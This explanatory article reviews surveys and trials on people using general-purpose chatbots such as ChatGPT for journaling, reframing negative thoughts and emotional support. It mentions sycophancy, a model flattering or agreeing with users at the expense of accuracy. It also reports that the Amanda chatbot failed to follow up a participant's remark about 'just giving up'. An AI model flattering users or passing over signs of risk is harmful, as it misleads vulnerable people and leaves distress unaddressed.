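# Using general-purpose chatbots for journaling and therapy-style support: benefits, over-trust and evidence

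## What does it mean to use a chatbot as a journal or therapist, and how many people do it?

General-purpose chatbots are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that hold conversations on any subject. Companies sell them for writing, coding, search and everyday questions, and did not design or test them as treatments for mental illness. Many people still type their worries into them and ask for comfort or advice.

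People confided in computer programs long before today's chatbots existed. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which picked keywords out of a user's sentence and turned them into questions. A user who mentioned their mother, for example, was prompted to say more about her. Although the program understood nothing they typed, users found it comforting and empathetic (Diel, Weber and colleagues, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 2026).

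Today the practice takes a few typical forms. One person writes a page about a quarrel with a sister, pastes it into a chatbot and asks what stands out. Another, after a bad meeting, types that their boss thinks they are useless and asks for help seeing it differently. A third returns every evening for a month to talk over whether to leave a partner.

Pasting a diary entry into a chatbot resembles expressive writing, a method the psychologist James Pennebaker began testing in the 1980s. Participants write about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a difficult experience, usually in several sessions of 15 to 30 minutes. In the classic form, they write for themselves and nobody comments on the text, so a chatbot's feedback is an addition.

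The person with the difficult boss is asking for reframing, which means replacing a distressing interpretation of a situation with a more balanced one that still fits the facts. Psychologists also call this cognitive reappraisal or cognitive restructuring. For example, if the boss criticised one report and praised two others, "that report needed more work" fits better than "I am useless". Reassuring the person that the boss is in a passing bad mood would not be reframing if the boss had already started dismissal proceedings, because it would not fit the facts.

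Reframing is one of the main techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy for changing unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. A client in CBT typically writes down troubling thoughts between sessions, checks them against the evidence with the therapist, and tries things they have been avoiding.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further so that its replies follow instructions and score well with raters. This further training is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

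When the user sends a message, the software assembles one long text. It begins with the company's instructions on tone and safety, which the user usually cannot see, and any preferences the user has saved, such as a wish for blunt answers. If a memory feature is on, the software adds notes or extracts from earlier conversations. The current conversation follows, ending with the new message. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the end of the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Many current models also generate written reasoning this way before the reply.

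The model's only information about the user is in the text it receives. A diary entry from March affects a reply in June only if the memory feature adds the entry, or a note about it, to that text. Because token selection is partly random, the same entry can also get a different comment on another day.

The model therefore gets only the user's account of the quarrel with the sister. A therapist who sees one client alone also hears mainly one side, but can watch how the client tells it and notice what changes from week to week. Typed messages don't show whether the user is crying, drunk or much thinner than in the spring. Some of the patients Diel and colleagues questioned used chatbots to count calories or plan weight loss, and one of them mentioned having bulimia. Unless the user mentions the illness, such a request looks the same as anyone else's.

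A therapist also has a duty of care, a legal and professional obligation to use reasonable skill and protect the client from foreseeable harm, and can lose their licence for neglecting it. Chatbots are unlicensed, nobody has to follow up when a user in trouble stops writing, and the conversations generally don't have the confidentiality of a therapy session.

### How many people do it

Surveys published in 2026 put the share of people who use chatbots this way at anywhere from under 3% to more than a third. The lowest figure comes from *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a questionnaire that students in England filled in at school. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed young members of a national American panel run by the research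 institute RAND. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled American adults in general, and SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* gives the sample and dates.

Diel and colleagues questioned first-time visitors to the psychotherapy clinic of a university hospital in Essen, Germany. The psychologist Dorit Hadar Shoval studied adults who already used generative AI. Gawel (2026) describes the study in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, but the exact figures come from Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article for the science site Hayadan (2026). The highest figures in the table come from an American online panel, reported in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, and a poll by the British charity Mental Health UK, reported in *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*.

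| Source | People asked | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11 to 18 | February to May 2025 | Choosing "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)" from a list of sources of mental health support, past year | 2.7% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults | February 24 to March 2, 2026 | Using AI for mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
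| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Ever asking an AI chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Blizovsky, on Hadar Shoval's study | 584 AI users in Israel | Reported November 2026 | Turning to AI at least once for emotional support or help with coping | 29.3% |
| Diel and colleagues | 812 psychotherapy outpatients in Germany | October 2025 to March 2026 | Ever having "used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health" | 30.1% |
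| *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* | 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 | October 2025 | Using AI tools for mental health support at least once in a typical week | 35.2% |
| Mental Health UK | 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over | October 27 to November 7, 2025 | Using AI chatbots for mental health support | 37% |

The estimates differ partly because the surveys covered different groups. Hadar Shoval counted people who already used AI, whereas KFF's 16% is a share of all adults, including those who never use it. Time windows differ too, and German patients counted as users if they had ever had a single conversation. But the American online panel counted only weekly users and still produced a higher figure than the German clinic. That suggests the sample matters at least as much as the question, since members of a commercial online panel may be keener on such tools than other people.

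The question's wording probably explains much of the low English figure. Most surveys ask people what they use AI for, but the English students saw a list of sources of mental health support, from websites to specialist services, that included chatbots. A teenager who told ChatGPT about a horrible day may not think of that as mental health support. Okechukwu and colleagues consider their estimate conservative for this reason. The sample also has weaknesses. Dolan (2026) notes in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that the schools were not randomly selected and that nearly 8,000 students stopped before they reached the question.

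Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, tried to reconcile published estimates that they said ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users. The 3% traces back to a count by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which classed 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations as emotional. This is a share of conversations rather than users, so a person who has one conversation about grief among fifty about spreadsheets adds very little to it.

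The reviewers' own estimate is about 27% of AI users, but it is rough because the surveys behind it include KFF's poll of all adults and one in which parents answered for their children. They found that the five polls that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, while the fourteen that did not, or did not report whether they had, averaged 35.8%. The two groups differ in other ways too, but the gap is still a reason to trust the lower figures somewhat more, particularly as the reviewers cite research suggesting that bots may write 30% to 50% of responses in unverified online surveys.

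The figures are also rising. McBain and colleagues found 13.1% in their previous survey, which was worded slightly differently. Younger adults are much more likely to use AI for mental health information. In KFF's poll, about 28% of adults under 30 had done so, compared with 8% of those over 50, according to *Chatbots and health advice*, a summary by Pennsylvania's hospital association (HAP).

Few users appear to have given up human help. In England, 92.1% of the students who used chatbots for support had also found support elsewhere, and only 52 students relied on AI alone. In the German clinic, the share of patients who had used a chatbot was similar among those who had never had psychotherapy (27.3%), those who had had it in the past (29.5%) and those who were currently having it (31.6%).

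Many people keep their chatbot use to themselves. Of the young users in McBain and colleagues' study, 63.3% had told nobody. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, which used a Belgian sample of first-year psychology students, 35 of the 42 chatbot users with experience of psychological treatment had not told their therapist.

The German study gives the closest look at how people with a diagnosed disorder use chatbots. Most users (62%) named ChatGPT, and 11% named Gemini. Very few named a purpose-built therapy chatbot, which its makers design, prompt or train to provide psychological support. Of the users who reported how often they had used a chatbot in the past three months, 54% used one weekly and 14% daily.

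One hundred patients described in their own words how they used chatbots. Seventeen mentioned acute distress or suicidal thoughts, sixteen mentioned making sense of complicated situations such as conflicts with other people, and thirteen mentioned learning about psychological conditions. Only one described writing everything down "like a diary". The question was open-ended, so patients may not have mentioned every use, but their answers suggest that journaling in the strict sense is a small part of this kind of chatbot use, at least among patients.

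Their opinion of the chatbots was lukewarm. On scales from 0 to 100, their average ratings were 72 for how understandable the answers were and 50 for trustworthiness. Of the 197 who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used a chatbot in one, and two-thirds of those had found it unhelpful. The researchers did not define "crisis", so it may cover anything from a terrible evening to a suicide attempt.

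Young people in the general population sound happier with chatbots, partly because of the answer options they were given. McBain and colleagues offered "very", "somewhat" and "not" helpful, and 91.7% of users chose one of the first two, mostly "somewhat". The English students could also answer "neither helpful nor unhelpful", which nearly a third did, while 55.9% chose "helpful".

### Why people turn to a chatbot

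About 65% of people who used AI for health questions in KFF's poll said a major reason was getting quick or immediate information or support, according to HAP. Far fewer said a major reason was being unable to afford a provider (19%) or not having a regular one (18%), KFF found. These answers also cover physical health, for which people often want only a quick look-up, so they may understate how much cost matters to someone who needs months of therapy. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), a researcher who worked on the RAND survey offers an explanation that did not come from users, pointing to the shortage of clinicians and the fact that a chatbot needs no appointment.

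In online posts, users put more emphasis on company. Among 315 mentions of benefits in *The ChatGPT Effect*, 25.7% concerned emotional support, 20.6% companionship, 19.0% availability and 13.7% help with self-reflection. Another 9.2% concerned freedom from judgement, the category most closely related to stigma. Shame and waiting lists keep many people out of therapy, and a chatbot avoids both by answering immediately and in private, but there is less evidence that these barriers drive chatbot use than that convenience does.

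### Why the link with distress does not settle anything

People who use chatbots this way tend to feel worse than those who do not. Among AI users in Israel who reported severe distress, 47% had turned to AI for support, compared with 29.3% of the whole sample. In England, a score one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher on a scale of depression and anxiety was associated with 46% higher odds of use, after adjusting for loneliness, bullying and other circumstances.

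This could mean that chatbots harm people, but it could equally well mean that distress leads people to use chatbots, just as it leads them to see doctors. McBain and colleagues found more chatbot use among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, but that doesn't show that physicians cause chatbot use. Both explanations may also be true, if a lonely person starts chatting for company and then sees less of friends.

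Or a third factor may explain the link. For example, patients at the German clinic who used chatbots had 68% higher odds of an eating disorder diagnosis than those who didn't. But both chatbot use and eating disorders are more common among young people, and the difference disappeared once Diel and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and other diagnoses. The link with anxiety disorders remained, though adjustment can only account for factors that researchers have measured.

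The same caution applies to fears that chatbots keep people from getting help. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a survey of Saudi women, found that those who used AI more were less inclined to seek professional help. The paper states that the direction of this relationship cannot be determined. Women who prefer to handle problems alone might well choose AI for that reason.

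### How to read a trial

A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not. With enough participants, the groups start out similar in distress, age, loneliness and other traits, including ones nobody measured. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, and not too many people have dropped out, the chatbot is the likely cause.

The size of the difference between the chatbot group and the comparison group depends heavily on what the comparison group does. A waitlist control group receives nothing until the trial ends. People often join a trial when they feel at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway. A waitlist accounts for this because both groups improve, but it doesn't account for the attention, daily routine and hope of getting better that come with any new treatment. An active control group does something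 of similar length and appeal, such as working through a self-help guide. Outperforming an active control is harder, and doing so is stronger evidence that the chatbot itself helps.

Researchers usually measure the outcome with short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions and a total of 0 to 21. A score of 10 on either questionnaire is a common threshold for further clinical evaluation.

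To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers convert the result into an effect size:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the chatbot group ends at 8 points on the PHQ-9 and the control group at 10, with a standard deviation of 5. Then d is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means the average person in the chatbot group is doing better than about 66% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Participants fill in these questionnaires themselves, and in a waitlist trial they know whether they got the chatbot, so some of a modest difference may reflect their hope that it would help.

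## Does feedback from a chatbot add anything to writing in a journal?

People who write about their feelings benefit a little even when nobody reads what they write, so a chatbot's feedback adds something only if it helps them more than writing alone.

### What writing achieves without AI

Experiments on expressive writing usually compare it with writing about something neutral, such as how participants organise their time. The largest meta-analysis pooled the results of 146 experiments. The average benefits for psychological and physical health were small, as Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues (2025) note in *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations*. People often feel worse just after writing about a trauma, and some researchers advise against doing it at home without support.

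That drawback led psychologists to try happier topics. Some ask people to describe their "best possible self", a future in which everything has gone as well as possible. Others ask for a letter of gratitude or an account of an intensely happy experience. Hoult and colleagues reviewed 51 experiments with adults who were not patients, and found the most consistent gains in well-being and positive feelings such as optimism. Results for anxiety, depression, stress and physical health were mixed. Writing about the good side of an upsetting experience did little. Only one of the four such studies that measured depression found a drop, and depression fell just as much in its control group.

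The reviewers rated 32 of the 51 experiments poor, 19 fair and none good. The most common serious flaw was analysing only the people who finished. People who get nothing out of daily writing are probably more likely to give up, so leaving them out tends to make the exercise look better than it is.

The effects of writing also depend on the person. In one study of 99 people caring for a relative or friend, writing about happy experiences reduced depression only among carers who could easily identify and describe their feelings. In another study, psychology students wrote about their best possible selves. Afterwards, students who rarely examined their emotions to cope with stress visited the health centre less often than the control group, while those who often did so visited more often.

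### What a reply could strengthen or replace

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why writing helps. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as a way for people to put emotions into words, organise what happened and work out what it means.

Someone writing in a journal about a quarrel with her sister may begin by saying only that the evening was awful. As she writes, she finds that "humiliated" describes how she felt better than "angry" does. Putting the events in order, she notices that the trouble began when money came up, before her sister said anything unkind. By the end of the page, she may have decided that the quarrel was really about who looked after their mother.

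A chatbot could strengthen any of these steps by asking a question, such as what she felt when her sister mentioned money. She then has to search her memory and find the words. It could also do the step for her by telling her that she felt humiliated because her sister doesn't value what she did for their mother. That explanation may be right, and she may be glad to hear it, but she has done less of the work herself. If it is wrong or merely flattering, she may adopt one she would not have reached on her own.

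A chatbot's reply can't undo the writing someone did before pasting in a finished entry, but expecting a reply might change what they write. In an experiment by Bui and colleagues, participants who wrote letters to a particular person expressed deeper feelings, while those who wrote private reflections expressed more personal thoughts, according to ratings by the model GPT-5.2. This only hints that an imagined reader matters, because the two groups had different instructions, and a chatbot may not affect people as a friend or parent would.

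### The first AI journals

Early systems mostly showed that people would use such tools. MindfulDiary, published in 2024, had a language model talk with psychiatric patients about their day to help them keep a diary. DiaryMate, from the same year, generated text that people could use in their entries.

MindScape turned phone data on students' sleep, walking, phone use and social activity into personalized journaling prompts. Twenty undergraduates at Dartmouth College used it for eight weeks, receiving these prompts for the first six and generic ones for the last two. They reported better well-being by the end, but there was no control group, so the improvement could have come from the prompts, the writing, the attention or the time of year.

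In *Not All Nudges Land*, Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal (2026) took 369 of the students' entries and compared phone data from the three days before and after each one. The relevant behaviour moved in the desired direction in 45.8% of cases. If journaling had no effect, the figure would still be expected to fall near or somewhat below half, because behaviour fluctuates anyway and the researchers counted no change as no improvement. The analysis therefore gives little reason to think the entries changed behaviour in the short term.

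Mehjabin and colleagues focus more on the differences between behaviours. Walking increased after 58% of relevant entries, but visits to fraternity and sorority houses increased after only 15%. The researchers suggest that journaling prompts have little effect on behaviour that depends on other people. Part of the gap may arise because students who seldom visit these houses will often have zero visits both before and after an entry, and so show no increase.

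In their exploratory analysis, entries that stated an intention to change were longer when improvement followed than when it didn't, with medians of 45 and 25.5 words. Students who wrote more may have been more determined.

Research has grown quickly since then. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics*, found 45 papers on language-model tools for tracking or reflecting on emotions, 38 of them from 2025 or the first half of 2026. Most of the 45 used OpenAI's GPT models, usually GPT-4o or older, and only one used GPT-5. Participants were mostly young and connected to a university.

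### A chatbot in place of a writing exercise

In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people with a relationship problem to talk to a chatbot or to write. They recruited participants online in July 2024, mostly in the UK, and excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or frequent emotional abuse. The final analysis covered 130 people in the chatbot group and 128 in the writing group.

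Amanda was GPT-4o with instructions to act as a relationship therapist. It was supposed to reflect back what the person had said, show empathy, ask one question at a time and give no advice for at least ten exchanges. People who paste a diary entry into a general-purpose chatbot could give it similar instructions, but probably few do.

The writing group spent a similar amount of time on an exercise that had helped married couples in an earlier trial. Participants first described how people behaved in a recent disagreement, leaving out thoughts and feelings. They then wrote about how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see it, what made that view hard to adopt, and how they could adopt it over the next two weeks. This exercise is a form of reframing and a tougher comparison than writing without prompts.

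The researchers had predicted that Amanda would do better. Instead, 13 of the 14 outcomes improved over time across the two groups, and the groups improved by similar amounts. The table gives average scores before the session, immediately after it and two weeks later.

| Outcome | Amanda | Writing exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Distress about the problem | 3.92, 3.57, 3.20 | 3.50, 3.37, 2.82 |
| Quality of communication about the problem | 4.63, 5.09, 5.30 | 4.62, 5.09, 5.33 |
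| Relationship satisfaction | 15.89, 16.30, 16.46 | 16.58, 16.75, 16.95 |
| General well-being | 4.08, 4.11, 4.30 | 4.14, 4.15, 4.32 |
| Withdrawing when the partner wants to talk | 3.11, 2.80, 2.75 | 3.16, 3.24, 3.05 |

The writing group was less distressed overall, but it had already been less distressed before the exercise began. From start to finish, distress fell by 0.72 points with Amanda and 0.68 with writing. Amanda's one advantage was that, immediately afterwards, people in that group were less likely to report withdrawing when their partner wanted to discuss a problem. The difference was no longer statistically significant two weeks later, and one positive result among 14 outcomes could easily be due to chance.

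These results don't show that the two methods work equally well. With about 120 people per group at follow-up, a simple comparison of final scores has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, so a small advantage for Amanda or for writing could have gone unnoticed. Vowels and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then test whether the data rule it out.

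The trial also doesn't establish that either method worked, because every participant used one of them. Participants joined when they had a problem on their minds, and many disagreements cool down within two weeks. The analysis also left out people who stopped the chat or couldn't start it. Those who remained were paid, and they were fairly happy with their relationships, which left limited room to improve.

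Participants rated Amanda 4.59 out of 5 for not making them feel judged and 4.35 for helpful responses. They rated its ability to offer new insights or perspectives lower (3.64), and many found it repetitive. Researchers who read the transcripts identified three remarks that called for a safety check. Amanda followed up on only one of them, and did not follow up when a participant wrote of feeling like "just giving up".

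The trial compared a conversation and a writing exercise, so it did not test whether feedback helps someone who has already written. It does give some reason to think that a person who dislikes writing could talk to a chatbot instead without losing much.

### Guidance from a chatbot, a clinician or a worksheet

A trial with cancer survivors comes closer to answering this question, because the AI group did write. *AI‐Enhanced Versus Clinician‐Guided Expressive Writing* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 120 people to four weeks of expressive writing with AI support, four weeks of expressive writing with online guidance from a clinician, or usual care. The trial ran from September 2024 to April 2025, and 111 people completed it.

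Depression fell substantially more in both writing groups than with usual care, with an effect size of 0.92 for AI support and 0.98 for clinician guidance. For anxiety, the effect sizes were 0.59 and 0.66. Clinician guidance reduced fear of the cancer progressing more than AI support did, with a difference of 0.62. Resilience rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. In interviews, participants associated the AI with easier access and less stigma, and valued the clinicians for their empathy.

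These are large effects for a writing exercise. An earlier trial, *Efficacy of expressive helping in adult hematologic cancer patients*, found that emotional writing alone brought little or no benefit to people who had received a stem cell transplant, while those who also wrote something to support other patients improved. In *Short- and long-term effects of expressive writing*, kidney cancer patients who wrote expressively had fewer intrusive thoughts a month later than those who wrote about neutral topics, but their depression scores were no better.

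One explanation is that guidance makes writing much more effective, whether it comes from a clinician or from software. Another is that usual care, like a waitlist, is easy to outperform, whereas the control patients in the kidney cancer study at least wrote something. A third group that wrote without guidance would have helped separate these explanations. The AI and clinician groups had similar scores, but with about 37 people finishing in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of almost half a standard deviation.

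*Moving Beyond Review* (Neshaei, Davis and Käser, 2026) more carefully isolated the effect of talking with a chatbot. The study involved 93 trainee medical assistants in Switzerland, who had to reflect in writing on events at work. Before writing, 45 of them talked with a GPT-4o chatbot, which asked why the event had gone well or badly, what skills it had required, whether they had experienced anything similar and what they would do differently. Software picked out key points from their answers and displayed them beside the page. The other 48 students answered the same questions in the same order in fixed text boxes.

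The chatbot made no detectable difference. Researchers scored each text for depth on a scale from 0 to 1, giving points for features such as explaining causes and planning changes. Average depth rose from 0.29 to 0.45 with the chatbot and from 0.28 to 0.47 with the text boxes. When participants wrote a new piece without help up to a week later, the averages were back to 0.30 and 0.33.

Even the temporary rise may be partly due to the study's design. Students scored higher for covering much the same points that the questions had just raised. The topic also changed. In the first and last sessions, students wrote about something that had gone wrong, but in the session with the tool they wrote about something they had handled well.

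Students treated the conversation much like a worksheet. Answers in both groups averaged about 18 words and got shorter as the students went along, and only three of the 45 chatbot users asked a question. A more talkative chatbot or a more personal topic might have engaged them more.

The study by Neshaei and colleagues is limited as evidence about journaling. It measured the quality of reflection, not mood, so the chatbot could still have affected mood. Both groups also received AI feedback showing which elements of a good reflection their drafts included and which were missing. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot's questions with the same questions on a form, and didn't test whether the feedback helped. When the researchers checked the feedback system, it was worst at recognising analysis, where a writer explains why something happened.

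### Questions or ready-made sentences

AI can also help while a person is writing, either by asking questions and leaving the text to the writer (scaffolding) or by supplying words or sentences (co-writing). Bui and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with 401 people, who spent at least 15 minutes writing either a gratitude letter or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. GPT-4o provided the help in every group.

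In the scaffolding version, a question appeared beside the text when the writer asked for one or stopped typing for 20 seconds. One example was "How has your friendship influenced or enhanced your experience with your hobby?" In the co-writing version, a suggested continuation appeared in faint type after the writer paused for about one second, and the writer could accept it by pressing Tab. After a participant typed the opening of a letter to "Baba", the system suggested thanking him for always being there.

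Life satisfaction, gratitude and positive feelings rose after writing. Negative feelings also rose; even a grateful letter can stir up sadness. Private reflection raised life satisfaction by about 2 points on a scale from 5 to 35, compared with about 1 point for letter writing.

Mood improved with co-writing but not with scaffolding. On a scale from −24 to 24, the balance of positive over negative feelings rose by 0.83 to 1.55 points with co-writing, depending on the type of writing. With scaffolding, it stayed the same or fell by up to 0.46. The changes were small, but the difference between the two kinds of help was unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also rated co-writing as easier and more pleasant to use.

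Scaffolding had a modest advantage in ownership. When participants used a slider to divide ownership of the text between themselves and the AI, those who had received questions gave themselves a larger share. But the groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked directly whether the text felt like their own. The kind of help also made no significant difference to how much control people felt they had or to whether they thought they or the AI had taken the lead.

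Within the co-writing group, people who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership and control. The correlation between acceptance and ownership, rated on a slider, was moderately strong (−0.43). People who cared less about the text may have been readier to accept suggestions, so this doesn't prove that accepting them caused the feeling. Most people accepted few suggestions, with average acceptance rates of 12% for letters and 18% for reflections. Accepting more was not associated with greater gains in well-being.

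Technical problems may have made scaffolding less effective. Sixteen per cent of people using it said the assistant was offline, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% of people using co-writing. The two versions also differed in how quickly help arrived and where it appeared on the screen, so the results can't be attributed only to whether the assistant offered questions or sentences.

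Everyone in the experiment had AI help, so it cannot show that AI adds anything to gratitude writing. Life satisfaction and gratitude also rose in many of the studies without AI that Hoult and colleagues reviewed, and participants here might have gained just as much by following the same instructions without AI. None of the experiments described so far compared people who wrote alone with people who wrote the same thing and then received a chatbot's comments. A trial of a chatbot, a student peer and a journal is more relevant to loneliness.

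### Can AI take over the reflection?

A more basic objection is that interpretation by AI removes the part of journaling that helps. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Reflective Agency*, where the title refers to a person's ability to make sense of their own experience independently. They draw on Aristotle's view that an action is voluntary when it begins in the person who acts and that person knows the circumstances. By analogy, they argue, an insight is not fully the writer's own if software offers it unasked and doesn't explain how it was reached. The researchers also worry that summaries and scores lead the writer to settle on one meaning of an experience before considering others.

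Researchers examined six apps. Day One mostly leaves the writing to the user and offers themed templates. Rosebud adds optional prompts and summarizes each entry as soon as the user finishes it. Mindsera goes further and can describe a person's state in percentages, such as 25% stress and 75% frustration. A writer who sees those numbers may stop asking what the frustration was about. The other three apps, Replika, Wysa and Youper, rely more on conversation.

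Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen preferred to start reflections themselves, always or most of the time. Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts. One wrote that journaling loses its value if "someone or something tells me what I'm supposed to feel". Others wanted more help, including one who would rely heavily on AI to interpret their experiences.

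The paper concludes that too much automation can erode agency, but the researchers did not measure this. They catalogued features and asked a small group about their preferences. Testing the claim would require following people over time to see whether those who receive interpretations become worse at producing their own. In Bui and colleagues' experiment, people who accepted more AI text felt less like authors, but their well-being did not improve any less, at least within a single session. A sense of authorship may matter in its own right, or only after months of use, but there is no evidence yet that losing some of it cancels the benefit of writing.

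AI can ask questions instead of offering interpretations, and some evidence supports this approach. Of the 20 app users, 15 found it very helpful when AI expanded their reflections, for instance with prompts, while 10 found summaries and tags very helpful. In the gratitude experiment, 12% of people who received questions said the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of co-writers. Co-writers more often complained that suggestions interrupted their train of thought.

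Questions can also interfere with writing. One participant found that reading each new question made them pause, which prompted another question, until "it would snowball". Questions also direct the writer's attention. Asking the woman who quarrelled with her sister why she felt unappreciated assumes that she did, while asking what happened next leaves her more choice about what to say.

People may also want the most guidance when they are least able to judge it. Kim and colleagues' respondents preferred more structured support when they were sad or anxious than when they were joyful or inspired. Someone too upset to begin may write only if given a suggested sentence, but the Swiss students' results suggest that people who can begin may do as well with a fixed list of good questions as with a chatbot that asks those questions.

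## Can a chatbot help someone rethink a negative thought?

Reframing is more structured than keeping a journal. CBT therapists teach it as a series of steps and have fairly definite ideas about what makes a good reframe, so researchers can judge a chatbot's reframes in addition to asking users how they feel.

### The steps, with an example

Suppose an employee sends her manager a proposal on Monday. By Thursday she has heard nothing, and she thinks: "My manager ignored my proposal, so I will be fired." She could work through it like this:

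1. State the situation, keeping to what a camera would have recorded. She sent a proposal on Monday and has had no reply. The word "ignored" doesn't belong here, because it is already a guess about the manager's reasons.
2. State the thought, including the prediction: "I will be fired."
3. Name the thinking trap, which is a common pattern of distorted thinking. Treating a prediction as certain is "fortune telling", and going straight to the worst outcome is "catastrophising".
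4. Weigh the evidence. The manager answered a colleague's proposal the same day, which is a little worrying. But her last review was good, nobody has complained about her work, and the manager is often slow at the end of the month.
5. Write an alternative that fits all of this.

A good alternative might be: "I haven't had an answer and I don't know why. My last review was good, so one unanswered proposal is unlikely to cost me my job. I'll ask tomorrow if he has read it." An overly positive one would be "He loves the proposal and is planning to promote me." She has no evidence for that either, and she will feel worse if he turns the proposal down.

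A reframe that explains away a real problem is harder to spot. Suppose the manager gave her a written warning in March and has since taken her off two projects. "He's probably just busy, and your job is safe" would then be kind and plausible, but wrong. A reframe that fits these facts would be "The silence proves little, but the warning is serious, so I need to find out what he expects and get some advice." Someone who wants reassurance may not mention the warning. If the chatbot goes straight from the thought to a soothing alternative, it skips the step that might have brought the warning up.

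### What makes a reframe good

In *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) worked with therapists to define seven attributes of a reframe. Their example is a person who loses a programming contest and thinks "I'll never become a successful programmer".

| Attribute | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing thinking traps | Corrects the distorted pattern | "I don't know what the future will bring" |
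| Rationality | Rests on sound evidence | "Just losing one hackathon doesn't define my failure" |
| Positivity | Stresses the bright side, sometimes too much | "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on" |
| Empathy | Acknowledges the feeling | "It is okay to feel disappointed for not winning the hackathon" |
| Actionability | Suggests something to do | "I can continue to practice and participate in hackathons" |
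| Specificity | Fits this situation rather than any setback | "One hackathon doesn't define my failure as a programmer" |
| Readability | Uses simple language | "I'll do well in the future" |

Fifteen mental health practitioners and clinical psychology students wrote two reframes for each of 300 negative thoughts. When a user entered a new thought, software looked up the five most similar cases and gave them to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, as examples. Three practitioners rated the results 4.11 out of 5 for helpfulness. A model that other researchers had trained only to make thoughts more positive scored 2.40, the lowest of the six systems compared.

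In a month-long field study, the researchers offered the tool on the website of Mental Health America, a charity, and 2,067 visitors took part. Some of them saw several reframes of their own thought that differed in one attribute and picked the one they liked best. They chose highly empathic versions 39.7% of the time and less empathic ones 25.5%. They also preferred highly specific versions (39.2%) to less specific ones (27.4%), but chose the most positive version less often (29.6%) than the least positive (38.3%). The researchers suggest that someone who is already upset finds it hard to adopt a very cheerful thought.

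Other visitors saw a single reframe and rated it. They rated specific reframes as more helpful than general ones (3.42 against 3.12 out of 5), and also gave higher ratings to reframes that suggested an action or addressed a thinking trap. Specific and actionable reframes also seemed easier to remember. Empathic reframes had been popular when people could choose, but empathy was not associated with higher helpfulness ratings. People may therefore pick a comforting reframe over one that would help them more, although these differences were small and the study did not measure anyone's symptoms.

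### Guiding the user through the steps

A year later the team tested a tool that takes the user through the whole exercise in five steps (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2024, *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*). The user types the thought, then the situation, then the emotion and its strength from 1 to 10. GPT-3 then lists the thinking traps it estimates to be most likely. For the thought "I'll never complete my PhD", it rated catastrophising 70% likely. Its first choice among 13 traps matched the experts' label 63% of the time. Finally, GPT-3 suggests three reframes, and the user edits one or writes their own.

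Of the 43,347 visitors who agreed to take part, 15,531 reached the final survey. Sharma and colleagues compared emotions before and after in 1,922 of them. The negative emotion weakened in 67.6%, stayed the same in 24.6% and grew stronger in 7.8%, with an average drop of 1.9 points. About 80% believed their reframe, and 66% said it helped them with the thought.

These figures leave out the nearly two-thirds who gave up, many of whom may have found the tool useless. The study also had no untreated group, so some of the drop may have happened without the model.

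The randomised parts of the study compared versions of the tool with one another:

| Feature that half the participants received | Participants | Result with and without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| A question about the situation | 1,636 | Helpfulness of the reframe 3.31 and 3.22 out of 5 |
| A question about the emotion | 4,016 | Belief in the reframe 3.72 and 3.87 out of 5 |
| Explanations of thinking traps and tips for overcoming them | 1,850 | No significant difference |
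| A button for more suggestions of a chosen kind | 2,165 | Drop in emotion 2.19 and 1.77 points |

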